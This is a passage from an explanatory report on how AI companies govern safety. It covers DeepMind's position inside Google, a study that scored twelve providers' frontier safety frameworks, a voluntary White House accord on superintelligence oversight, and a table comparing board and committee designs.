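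DeepMind was asking its owner to give up control of a laboratory it funded. OpenAI had avoided that problem by placing its nonprofit above the business before most of the investors arrived. DeepMind's leaders could still argue for caution inside Google, where their expertise gave them influence, but they had no board of their own that could overrule the parent company. Outside stockholders could not impose an independent structure either, because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes.

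### What companies promise on paper

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. The researchers scored each company on each criterion, quoted the relevant passage and explained their reasoning, then weighted the scores to obtain an overall percentage.

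Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The gap was largest for governance, where the median was 20 per cent and combining the best existing practices would score 75 per cent. Most companies had no dedicated executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Many policies did not make clear who had the final say or a veto.

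The researchers scored companies' written commitments, not their conduct, so a company may do more or less than its score suggests. They assessed whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and acknowledged that scoring involves judgement. The percentages are therefore more useful for finding missing rules than for ranking companies by safety.

Two months after the study ranked Anthropic's policy first, the company removed its pause commitment. The researchers had already warned that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Anthropic's new condition about having a significant lead is such a rule. The written policy was still useful to a board because the directors had to approve an explicit change that outsiders could see. Without a written commitment, a company could have dropped the same practice unnoticed.

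### The board committee in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

The same committee would have very different power at each company. Anthropic and OpenAI already have safety committees, and some members of each depend on a body other than the chief executive for their seats. At Meta, Zuckerberg could replace any member at the next board election. An external auditor might help more, but only if it reported directly to the committee and the committee could hire and dismiss it.

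### The designs against the five conditions

OpenAI's committee faces its clearest test if it orders a long halt that executives oppose, and no such order is publicly known. The other designs face similar tests:

| | Anthropic's trust | Founder control at Meta | DeepMind within Google | The accord's committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Balance profit, the mission and people affected | Mainly what the founder chooses to pursue | Google's aims and its published safety policy | Oversight of internal controls |
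| Action | Elects most directors, who can dismiss the chief executive | Directors can dismiss him, but he can replace them | Can advise or refuse, but Google can overrule | Depends on each company |
| Observability | Can request information, with exceptions | Mostly management's reports | Leaders know their own research closely | Perhaps through the external auditor |
| Model | Few AI safety specialists | Depends on whom the founder elects | Strong, since researchers run the laboratory | Depends on the members |
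| Holding a decision | Founders and employees may be able to overrule it | Only decisions the founder accepts | Only decisions Google accepts | No legal force |
| Event that would test it | Trustees replace directors to stop a release the founders want | Directors dismiss the founder over safety | DeepMind refuses a release that Google wants | The committee blocks a release that the chief executive wants |
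| Has it happened? | Not publicly | Not publicly | Not publicly; Google did refuse it independence in 2021 | Not publicly |
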